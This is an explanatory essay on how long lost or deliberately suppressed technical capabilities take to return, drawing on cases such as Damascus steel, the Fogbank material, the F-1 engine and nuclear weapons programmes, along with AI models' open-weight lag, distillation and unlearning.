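# How Quickly Lost or Suppressed Technical Capabilities Return

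## What counts as losing a technical capability and getting it back?

A technical capability is the practical ability to produce a given technical result. It takes in the knowledge, skills, materials and equipment that the result needs, so people can lose a capability while the books that describe it stay on the shelf. Some capabilities have stayed away for a very long time. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera Mechanism, a geared astronomical calculator, around the end of the second century BC, and Freeth, Bitsakis, Moussas and colleagues (2006), in *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, describe it as more complex than any known device for at least a thousand years afterwards. Others come back almost at once: on 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released an AI model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that equalled the test score of Anthropic's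 Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before, by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Both intervals are return times, measured from a capability's loss, suppression or first secret achievement to its reappearance elsewhere. The two cases otherwise have little in common. The Greek craft lapsed and, as far as the evidence shows, nobody tried to end it. Anthropic still had its capability, and sold access to its model while keeping the model itself private. This is a mild case of suppression, which is a deliberate attempt to keep a capability from others or from everyone by secrecy, ban, withdrawal or deletion.

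The value of suppressing a capability depends largely on the length of the delay. A company that withholds a dangerous model gains roughly the time its rivals need to build an equally capable one. When a treaty ends a weapons programme, the delay is the time until some government wants to restart it, plus the time that government would need to do so.

### The parts of a capability

The most careful work on what a capability consists of is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a state needs besides the will to build a bomb: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can run a large construction project, and somewhere to build and test the device. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*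 (2023) divides a weapons complex more abstractly into materials, competencies, institutions and "meanings", which are roughly what people take the weapons to be for. Meanings affect return times because a capability that nobody wants can remain absent for centuries even if every other part is obtainable.

A coarser division, which works for crafts, bombs and software alike, splits a technical capability into four parts: knowledge that the result can be achieved, a method, the skill to carry it out, and the materials and equipment.

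Knowledge that something is possible is the easiest of these to acquire and the hardest to take back. Before August 1945, a government considering an atomic bomb had to weigh the chance that the effort would fail completely. After Hiroshima, every government knew a bomb could be built, without needing any documents to prove it. On a smaller scale, AI developers learn from a published test score that a result is achievable.

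Method and skill are harder to tell apart. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, borrows the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can store, copy and send. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not fully written down and pass on through practice and contact. The usual example is riding a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that nobody teaches it by handing a child a list of instructions.

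Carrigan's own example is Iran's programme to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but a significant number of their centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. They eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Fabric gloves solved the problem. Carrigan guesses that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work before learning this.

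The story fits the definition awkwardly, because "Wear gloves" is easy to write down and was simply missing from the instructions the Iranians had. Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, objects to Carrigan on the general ground that no permanent sharp line separates explicit from tacit knowledge. The objection seems right. Some of what passes for tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, and a competent team can rediscover it by trial and error in weeks. The rest can't be written down at all, and a team without a teacher may need years of practice to acquire it. A claim that a capability "depends on tacit knowledge" therefore implies little about how quickly it will return unless one knows how much of each kind is involved.

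### Where an AI model keeps its skills

AI models divide up differently because of how developers make them. A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers called weights, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training software then feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words, for weeks or months, on many thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the model can translate or write programs, because predicting text well required those skills.

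Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model, given suitable computers. Like a craftsman's tacit skill, they hold an ability that nobody wrote down, and an engineer cannot work out instructions for it by inspecting the numbers. But weights are much easier to pass on, because a file of them can be copied perfectly in the time a download takes, while a craftsman needs years to teach a skill and may fail.

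After the first long round of training, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further from its existing weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. Because the model already handles language, fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original run. This makes it practical for an outsider who has the weights to add skills the developer left out or restore ones the developer removed.

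Distillation is training one AI model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student gives similar answers. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, not its weights, and a company that sells access to a model routinely provides answers to its customers. Distillation can quickly spread a skill that an existing model has, but it cannot create skills that no existing model has.

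An AI capability has four parts: the weights, the data, the training code and the computing power. Anyone with the weights and a modest amount of computing power can use the capability. Rebuilding it from scratch takes the other three parts, along with people who know how to keep a large training run from going wrong. Releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, therefore lets others use the capability but does not necessarily let them rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland did publish weights, data and training code together, but few developers do.

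### What each kind of loss takes away

Events that people describe in the same words ("the technology was lost", "the model is gone") remove quite different parts.

| Event | What goes missing | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Tacit skill, as practitioners die without successors; later the equipment, and sometimes the written method too | Finished products, ruins, scattered texts |
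| Secrecy | For outsiders only: the method, and at first perhaps the knowledge that the thing can be done | Everything, in the hands of the holder |
| Research moratorium | Practice, and with time the skill that practice keeps up | Publications, equipment, trained people |
| Withdrawal of an AI model | Outsiders' access to the model | The company's weights, data and code; answers that users saved; public knowledge of what the model could do |
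| Deletion of an AI model | The weights | Data, code, staff and computing power; any copy that someone else holds |
| Unlearning | One skill or body of knowledge, in one set of weights | The material that taught the skill; every other model that has it |

Given enough time, neglect can remove every part of a capability, while deliberate measures mostly remove only one. Even deleting a model's weights leaves everything that was used to produce them. Which part is missing matters more than how thoroughly it was removed, because someone who wants the capability back has to replace only that part. Computing power, for example, is easier to replace than a generation of bomb designers because it can be bought.

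Unlearning is further training meant to remove a particular skill or body of knowledge from a trained model. Developers adjust the weights until the model stops giving, for instance, correct answers about dangerous viruses. This differs from data filtering, in which developers leave material out of the training data so that a model never learns the skill from it. A model that has undergone unlearning once had the skill, and its weights may still hold much of what the skill depends on, so the word "unlearning" may overstate what the method achieves.

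Researchers can test whether unlearning removed a skill or only hid it by measuring how much training restores it, often as a share of the training needed to learn it from scratch. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn a skill and, after unlearning, 200 to get it back. Relearning takes 2 per cent as many examples, which suggests that the unlearning mostly hid the skill.

### Ways of getting a capability back

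Rediscovery means reaching a result again without access to the earlier work. Reconstruction means recovering a capability with the help of surviving records, samples, people or products. Reconstruction should be faster because it starts with more information or materials, and cases of one are poor evidence about the other. The two can be hard to separate in practice. A team that knows only that a rival succeeded still has useful information, and most modern "independent" discoveries are independent only in the looser sense that the team knew of the success but hadn't seen the work.

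Copying is narrower than either, and means duplicating a working thing or following instructions so complete that no problem remains to solve. Model weights can be copied in this way, but very little else in the history of technology can. A leak is a way for material to reach someone, and how much time it saves depends on what leaks. If a model's weights leak, the recipient can run the model that day.

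A leaked bomb design helps much less. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it, with excellent physicists and Stalin's highest priority. According to *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Some of that time went on producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, but the designers also had to create much of the technological skill afresh. The paper argues that rebuilding the bomb after its designers had gone would likewise involve some reinvention "rather than simply copying".

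### When the clock starts and stops

The same Soviet bomb shows how much a return time depends on the dates chosen. The Americans tested their first device on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its copy four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949. But Soviet intelligence had learnt of the Western research as early as September 1941, and counting from then gives almost eight years. The count from 1945 measures how long the American monopoly lasted. The count from 1941 is better for asking how long a rival needs after the first hint, although the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival during much of that period.

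End dates cause similar trouble. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka puts it at 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day its weights came out, and at 93 days on 3 December 2026. The larger figure counts the days from when a closed model first reached the best open-weight score to that December date. The start date is also uncertain because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The lag also depends on which result is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found open-weight models four months behind on average on its general index in early 2026, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for computer security.

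Capabilities that never came back have no return date, so a list of return times leaves them out and makes recovery look quicker and more certain than it is. But if a second government secretly solved a problem, the recorded return time is too long.

### The rediscovery rate

Where many similar secrets exist at once, such as undisclosed flaws in software, researchers can ask a simpler question than how long each one lasted. The rediscovery rate, r, is the share of still-secret items that someone else finds in a given period, usually a year. If r stays constant, a share 1 − r of the items remains secret after one year, (1 − r)² after two, and (1 − r)ᵗ after t years. Setting that last expression equal to one half and solving for t gives the half-life, the time by which others have found half the items:

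half-life = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − r))

In an invented example, an agency holds 100 secret flaws and outsiders find 10 per cent of the remaining ones each year. After one year 90 are still secret, after two years 81, after six about 53 and after seven about 48. The formula gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.105, or about 6.6 years. This is more than five years because each year's 10 per cent comes out of a smaller stock. The flaws stay secret for about nine and a half years on average, longer than the half-life, because a few stay hidden for decades.

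The assumption of a constant rediscovery rate is weak. It implies that a flaw kept secret for ten years is as likely to come out next year as one found last week, which would be surprising. Outsiders tend to find the easy flaws first, so the rate falls as harder ones are left, but a new tool or a burst of interest can then raise it again for all the remaining flaws. A half-life calculated from one year's rediscoveries is therefore a fair guide to the next year or two, but not to the next twenty.

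## How long did techniques lost through neglect take to recover?

A rediscovery rate makes little sense for crafts that lapsed through neglect, because nobody was looking for them for most of the time they were missing. It is better to measure both years absent and years of serious effort. Years absent run from the last time anyone could produce the result to the first time someone could do so again. Years of serious effort include only the time people spent trying to recover it. A craft may be absent for a thousand years but recovered after three years of effort, and only the years of effort are much of a guide to what happens when someone badly wants a capability back.

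### Two American restarts

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried on US Navy submarines. The fullest official account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to the report, the United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. The production plant stopped work in the 1990s, and by 2000 only a small pilot plant remained. That year the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began refurbishing the W76 and needed Fogbank again. Almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left.

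NNSA expected Fogbank to be hard to make again, but its plans for avoiding delays failed. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, practise on the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the pilot work lost its funding after 2003 and got only part of it back. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules. NNSA dropped the substitute early because, having made Fogbank before, it was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort named "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

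That makes eight years of effort, but lost knowledge accounts for only some of them. NNSA had expected two years of test runs to be enough to perfect the process. The plant opened late, and the first warhead followed about two and a half years later. GAO notes that the plant's delay matched the programme's almost exactly. The $69 million often quoted as the price of rediscovering Fogbank was the overrun: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby. It excludes whatever NNSA had originally budgeted. How closely the new material matches the old is secret.

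NASA took more trouble over the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket. Sixty-five flew between 1967 and 1973, according to *Blast from the Past* (2013). The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle* describes how Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, filled twenty volumes with technical records and taped interviews with its staff about the tricks they had learned for making awkward parts. Several complete engines also survived, though the tooling for the rocket did not.

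In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that reopening the F-1 production line would cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, apparently without the test stands. That was about 18 per cent of the $1.77 billion, also in 1991 dollars, that the original eight-year development had cost. Rocketdyne still employed 248 people with F-1 experience, and another 76 who had retired were willing to help. NASA never placed an order, so the estimate was never tested. An encouraging precedent was Rocketdyne's 1989 restart of a Delta rocket engine line that had been closed since 1968.

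No one has built a new F-1 rocket engine, but NASA engineers took old ones apart and fired one component, the gas generator that powers the fuel pumps. Reeves (2013), in *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*, reported the last of 11 firings on 24 January. NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion* presents the tests as a starting point for a cheaper new engine, but the Space Launch System flew in 2022 with solid-fuel boosters. *Technically Lost*, an essay on vanished inventions, overstates what happened when it lists the F-1 among technologies that people lost and then recovered, and says engineers had to re-engineer almost all of it in 2013.

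The engineers found that workers had built each engine by hand, with quirks that no drawing showed. At least one bolt needed a specially made tool to remove it. Writers disagree on whether NASA kept all the Saturn V documents. The Space Review reports that a search of several archives found nothing close to a full set, and that one probably never existed. Missing documents hardly affect the return time, since even perfect drawings would have called for parts that nobody sells any more.

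### Damascus steel

The wavy, light-on-dark pattern of Damascus blades comes from bands of tiny carbide particles in the steel. Smiths forged the blades from small ingots of Indian steel called wootz. Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch (*The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*, 1998) date the last of the best blades to about 1750 and doubt that anyone made even poor ones after the early nineteenth century. Other writers give dates as late as 1903.

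Their explanation is that the mines with the right ore may have run out. Steel forms the pattern only if it contains traces of certain elements, chiefly vanadium, and an ingot that has them looks exactly like one that doesn't. Without that ore, smiths following the old procedure would have got plain blades and stopped teaching the technique. If good ore had turned up later, nobody would have known how to use it. This remains a theory, because nobody has the data on Indian ores needed to test it.

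In the eighteenth century, and again in the nineteenth, smiths in Paris tried and failed to forge Indian ingots into Damascus blades. Two Stanford metallurgists, Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby, published a recipe in 1979 and 1980, but a 1985 conference in New York concluded that no known smith could make the blades. Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven – Wadsworth Jousting Tournament* objects that Käthe Harnecker, a smith in Solingen, had produced patterns as good as Stanford's by 1924, though it concedes that hers fell short of the finest old ones.

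Alfred Pendray, a Florida blacksmith, and John Verhoeven, a metallurgist at Iowa State University, got furthest. Verhoeven (2016) recounts that Pendray had spent several years making hundreds of ingots on his own before telephoning him in 1988. Some of Pendray's blades matched the old ones well, but many did not, and he couldn't tell why. The two published a method in 1992, still without knowing what made it work, and Verhoeven spent about four years investigating other causes because he didn't believe such a small trace of anything could matter.

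Pendray had been using a variety of irons, and his breakthrough was finding that he consistently got a pattern when he combined a high-purity iron with Sorel iron, a Canadian foundry iron he got from a nearby works. By the end of 1994, all eight attempts with that mixture had succeeded, and all three with the high-purity iron alone had failed. In late 1995 the two men added suspected elements to the pure iron. Sulphur and phosphorus had no effect. A mixture of vanadium, chromium and titanium produced the pattern, and chemical analysis pointed to the vanadium, of which 0.004 per cent was enough.

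The new blades match the old ones well, with the same surface pattern and internal structure. Of seven old blades that Verhoeven and colleagues analysed, six contained enough vanadium to be effective and the seventh had enough manganese to serve instead. *Damascus Steel Revisited* (2018), by Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues, adds that a half-forged bar from an Indian armoury had undergone a heat treatment that the researchers had worked out independently. Responding to earlier criticism, Wadsworth and Sherby said that the Iowa group had not followed their recipe properly and had compared the results with an untypical sword. *Technically Lost* holds that nobody can reliably reproduce the steel even now, which is hard to reconcile with eight successes in a row. Knife Steel Nerds' *Damascus, Steel and Knife Properties* describes another smith who makes wootz with niobium instead of vanadium.

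### A cure, a concrete and a calculator

In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, tried six remedies for scurvy on twelve sailors, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. According to *Technically Lost*, the Royal Navy had made lemon juice routine by 1799 and in 1860 replaced it with the juice of West Indian limes, which did not work. People used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely, and steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, so the change did no visible harm.

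The loss of the cure for scurvy became clear in 1875–76, when the disease crippled a British Arctic expedition that had lime juice in its stores. An Admiralty committee blamed the sledging parties for not taking the juice with them. Other doctors later suspected tainted meat. In 1907 two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, gave guinea pigs scurvy while studying a different disease, which provided a way to test foods. By 1918 researchers in London had shown that lime juice was far weaker against scurvy than the juice of lemons, which shops had sold throughout.

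Roman harbour builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that set under water. The architect Vitruvius wrote the recipe down and his book survived. The technique may have declined for lack of ash. Étienne Fortier-Dubois suggests in *We rarely lose technology* that unsafe trade routes made it scarce in the early Middle Ages, while builders went on using ordinary mortar. Dutch engineers were using a German ash in waterworks by the seventeenth century. When John Smeaton needed a mortar for the Eddystone lighthouse in 1756, he ran his own tests on different limes, chose a mixture with Italian ash, and finished the tower in 1759.

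Explaining why the Roman material lasts has taken much longer. *Lessons from a lost technology* discusses a 2013 study in which Jackson and colleagues examined samples drilled from 2,000-year-old harbour works. The survival of Roman structures doesn't prove that modern concrete is worse. *The Curious Case Of Rome’s Unbreakable Concrete* points out that most of those still standing contain no steel and are in mild climates, whereas modern bridges face frost, road salt and heavy loads. The bad Roman concrete also collapsed long ago, so only the better work is left to compare.

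Nobody knew there was an Antikythera Mechanism to recover until 1901, when divers brought up its corroded remains from a shipwreck. By then, European clockmakers had been using complex gearing for about five centuries, perhaps helped by simpler geared calendars that Byzantine and Islamic craftsmen had made in the intervening centuries. Scholars needed most of the twentieth century to understand the fragments, and they could trace much of the gearing only with X-ray scans published in 2006. Working replicas exist, but their planetary displays are partly conjecture because those gears are missing.

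Greek fire has no confirmed recovery. The Byzantines sprayed this burning liquid at enemy ships from about 672, and divided up the knowledge so that nobody held all of it. Fortier-Dubois recounts that Arabs and Bulgars captured fireships but still failed to copy the weapon. It disappears from accounts of battles in the early 1200s, possibly because the Byzantines had themselves forgotten how to make it. Secrecy and neglect probably both played a part. No sample survives, so a modern chemist who found the right mixture couldn't confirm it, whereas Verhoeven and Pendray had museum swords to check their work against.

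### How much of the absence was lack of demand?

| Case | Years absent | Years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Complex gearing (Antikythera) | At least 1,000 | None known before the clockmakers; about 50, on and off, to work out this design |
| Roman marine concrete | Roughly 1,000, less in some places | About 3, for a working equivalent |
| Damascus steel, best grade | About 240 | 7 jointly, after several by Pendray alone and many failures by others |
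| Cure for scurvy (Royal Navy) | About 50 | About 30, mostly on wrong theories |
| F-1 engine | 53 since its last flight, and still absent | None beyond studies and tests of old parts |
| Fogbank | About 20 | 8, with interruptions |
| Greek fire | About 800, and still absent | Unknown; rivals' attempts failed |

Lack of demand largely explains why the gearing, the concrete and the F-1 in the table stayed lost, and Fogbank was missing for about a dozen years before anyone asked for it. *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008) presents an economic model based on the same idea. A temporary fall in population or productivity makes some techniques unprofitable, so people neglect them and the next generation never learns them. When conditions recover in the model, people have to rediscover the techniques slowly, so a short drop in demand can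 cause a long absence.

Scurvy fits the explanation badly. Sailors and explorers wanted a cure throughout, but the belief that they already had one delayed them. Greek fire also fits badly, since the empire's enemies were eager to have it. Damascus steel fits partly, since collectors and metallurgists wanted the secret but no army did, so there was little money for the work. For example, when Pendray first came to Iowa, Verhoeven bought a second-hand power hammer for $2,000 out of a discretionary fund.

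Lack of demand therefore explains most of the very long absences, but recovery could still be slow once work began. A blacksmith and a professor took seven years to reproduce Damascus steel, and a national weapons agency with a large budget took eight to recover a different technique. Much of the time spent on Damascus steel went into finding out which detail mattered, so a bigger budget would have helped only if it had led someone to test vanadium sooner.

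### Was anything ever truly lost?

Some writers think the loss of technology is exaggerated. The technology writer Kevin Kelly said in 2011 that no "species of technology" had ever died out worldwide. According to *Technically Lost*, readers offered counterexamples such as radium suppositories and the boarding planks of Roman warships, but every one still survived somewhere in some form. Fortier-Dubois dismisses most of the usual candidates. He says that Archimedes' heat ray almost certainly never worked, that Stradivari was just a very good violin maker, and that several marvels existed only in one inventor's head. He argues that useful techniques are hard to lose because people write them down or can take the product apart. He does accept that Greek fire was lost, and that Damascus steel was lost for a time.

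*Technically Lost* sorts a longer list by how deep the loss went and ends with one invention that has been neither recovered nor equalled, an early electronic music machine called the Electronium, though elsewhere it also counts an Italian's method of petrifying corpses. Yet it also quotes the historian Beatrice Heuser, who writes that until the late eighteenth century people repeatedly forgot inventions and rediscovered them centuries later. Aiyar and colleagues likewise call technological regress common before industrialization. Such lists also miss any technique that left no trace.

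Much of the disagreement is about which date to judge from. The sceptics are right about all seven cases by today's standards, since there are now better calculators than the Antikythera Mechanism, better incendiaries than Greek fire, and vitamin C tablets. SpaceX's Starship, which first flew in 2023, has about twice the lift-off thrust of the Saturn V, from 33 smaller engines. But the sceptics are wrong about several cases if the loss is judged from when it happened. Nothing replaced the Greek gearing for a thousand years, sailors went without a reliable cure for scurvy for about fifty years, and no American rocket matched the Saturn V's thrust until 2022.

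The return date that matters also depends on whether a user needs the original technique or only its function. A replacement may provide the function long before anyone recovers the technique. The Navy wanted Fogbank itself because past nuclear tests had proved it, but by 2009 NNSA expected to have a certified substitute to use if production failed again.

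## Can a society forget how to build nuclear weapons?

Fogbank, which took eight years to make again, is only one material in one warhead. In a 1995 paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the ability to build nuclear weapons at all could be lost in a similar way. The two sociologists thought that building a bomb takes much more than knowing the physics. They agreed that the physics is in every university library, which is the usual reason for believing that nobody can "uninvent" the bomb.

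"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing and making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge, which lasts only while people practise and teach it. If all design stopped for long enough (the paper suggests two generations), the last people with that knowledge would die without successors. The documents would survive, but a new team would first have to rediscover whatever was missing from them. Development would then be partly reinvention, and there is no reason in principle to expect reinvention to be easier than the original work.

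This claim is about time and cost, since a determined state might still succeed. The time needed depends on how much of the work relies on skill that nobody wrote down.

### What the physicists expected and what the designers said

The founders of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, did not expect to need much skill of this kind. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. A plan that autumn called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to around 3,000.

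Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much of it came from practical engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. Understanding the physics was therefore far from enough. It is harder to say whether the missing knowledge was tacit, because it could have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that the physicists happened not to have. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the history suggests it was tacit, but admit that historians had not examined that history with this question in mind.

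More direct evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion, but they still described their work as an art. One said that the programs explained 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers relied on judgement for the rest, and thought a prediction of a bomb's energy pretty good if the test came within 25 per cent of it. A newcomer with a suitable physics degree needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. By one interviewee's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

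Governments were discussing a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and designers who opposed it had a motive to say that their judgement would decline without tests. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of judgement. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined warheads with little margin for error, whereas bulkier, simpler weapons tolerate more error. The interviews are therefore good evidence that a country could lose the ability to make a modern arsenal, but weaker evidence that it could lose the ability to make any bomb.

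An earlier pause in testing gives some support to the designers' worries. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, which is too short a time for a skill to die out. But older staff recalled that people came to trust their calculations more during the pause, even though they couldn't check them, especially as senior colleagues left. A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on many of those in the stockpile.

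### The laser that would not work

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), the best-known study of tacit knowledge in a laboratory, examined how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a laboratory in Quebec had invented. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that everyone who tried to build one from written articles alone failed. Their devices looked like lasers but produced no beam.

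Scientists who had only a circuit diagram built lasers that could not work because the wire between a large, heavy component and the electrode it fed was too long. The diagram didn't show distances, so they naturally stood the component on the bench. Scientists who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a frame to hold it close to the electrode.

Once somebody knows that the length of the wire matters, they can pass it on in a single sentence. Like the gloves in the Iranian centrifuge plant, it is a detail that people could have written down but had not. Visiting a laboratory where the experiment works often solves this kind of problem (Collins 2001), but after a gap of two generations there would be no such laboratory to visit.

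The laser study shows that instructions can look complete to both writer and reader and still lack something essential. It is weaker evidence of how long a well-funded team would take to find the missing detail on its own. Over time, machines can also come to do what once took skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories with a technician who had "golden hands" and which any laboratory can now do with a machine it buys. If industry keeps making the relevant machines for other customers, a weapons team starting after a long gap would have less to learn than the pioneers did.

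### How long later programmes took

People in later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and most of these programmes also had some help. The table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the six countries that had openly tested a nuclear device by 1995.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
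| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | A few scientists who had worked on producing material for the American project |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training and equipment, but little about weapons |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

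All five later programmes were slower than the first. The British case is the most informative because the team had the people as well as the documents. Its members wrote a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". A 1944 plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, but by early 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The Soviet team also underestimated how many people it would need. When its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number.

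But missing skill is only one reason these programmes were slow. No later country had America's wartime budget and industry. In Britain, other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff, and China had to train tens of thousands of peasants to look for uranium and refine it.

The results of the first tests also count against the argument, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. As far as anyone knows, all five later countries succeeded at the first attempt, which is surprising if success depends on skills that only a previous team could teach. The conspicuous failures were in America, at Livermore, a second weapons laboratory founded in 1952. Livermore could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that one left the test tower standing. It had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so its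 failures may reflect ambition more than a lack of inherited skill.

The hydrogen bomb fits the argument even less well. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb. Of the four countries that followed, only France took longer, and China took three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that written knowledge helps more at this stage. The later countries also knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built, whereas doubts about feasibility had held the Americans back.

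From the mid-1970s, Iraq collected the published literature on nuclear weapons, obtained relevant software and bought advanced equipment from companies in at least seven countries. It still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the effort in 1991. A shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons. Another was that Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, which left Iraq with a harder way of producing fissile material. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to master it.

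### Three physicists without a teacher

The Nth Country Experiment seems to contradict all this. Livermore wanted to know whether the next country to want a bomb, the "Nth", could design one without access to secrets. It chose three physicists with recent doctorates who, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, were selected for their ignorance of the subject. Their task was to produce "a credible weapon design" using only unclassified information. They worked for about two and a half years, from 1964 to 1967, and the laboratory judged that they had succeeded.

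The result makes it very unlikely that a society would forget the basic design of a bomb while its libraries survived, because a later generation could work it out as the three beginners did. MacKenzie and Spinardi largely accept this, and mention reports of undergraduates drafting roughly feasible designs from public documents. Their argument is mostly about the next stage, making real parts and finding out whether they work. The three physicists stopped before that stage, which had occupied most of the staff at Los Alamos and in Britain.

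The experiment also did not test whether people could produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Knowledge alone is not enough to produce it. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. Even in August 1945, when it had the knowledge and every plant was running, the United States had enough enriched uranium for one bomb and, as Dennis notes, would not have had enough for another until January 1946.

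Nearly every country in the table had to produce its fissile material and design its weapon at the same time, so the dates don't show how long the design alone would have taken. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi do not estimate it. A state that could buy or steal the material might be much quicker, and they do not rule out a crude device built by people willing to take short cuts. South Africa took some short cuts, though according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence could still follow its small, secret programme in reasonable detail. Controls on fissile material are therefore a more dependable obstacle than the loss of design knowledge, and their nearest counterpart in AI is controls on computing power.

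### Can a laboratory keep a skill that it no longer uses?

MacKenzie and Spinardi also feared that the knowledge could be lost by accident. If testing ended for good, the people who had seen their designs explode would retire, and their successors would have to vouch for ageing weapons without that experience. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and has since spent heavily on simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

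Benjamin Sims, a researcher at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke gave a less gloomy account in 2012, which Nick Ritchie summarises in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. They describe the American effort as repair. The laboratories rebuilt their facilities, found a new purpose in looking after old weapons, and came to rely on modelling for knowledge they had once got from tests. On this view, weapons knowledge needs constant maintenance and revision and can change form without disappearing.

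Sims and Henke show that a rich state can keep a capability if it keeps paying for it, and they stress how much effort this took. A state that had given up its weapons would have little reason to make that effort, so their evidence is a better response to the fear of accidental loss than to the original argument.

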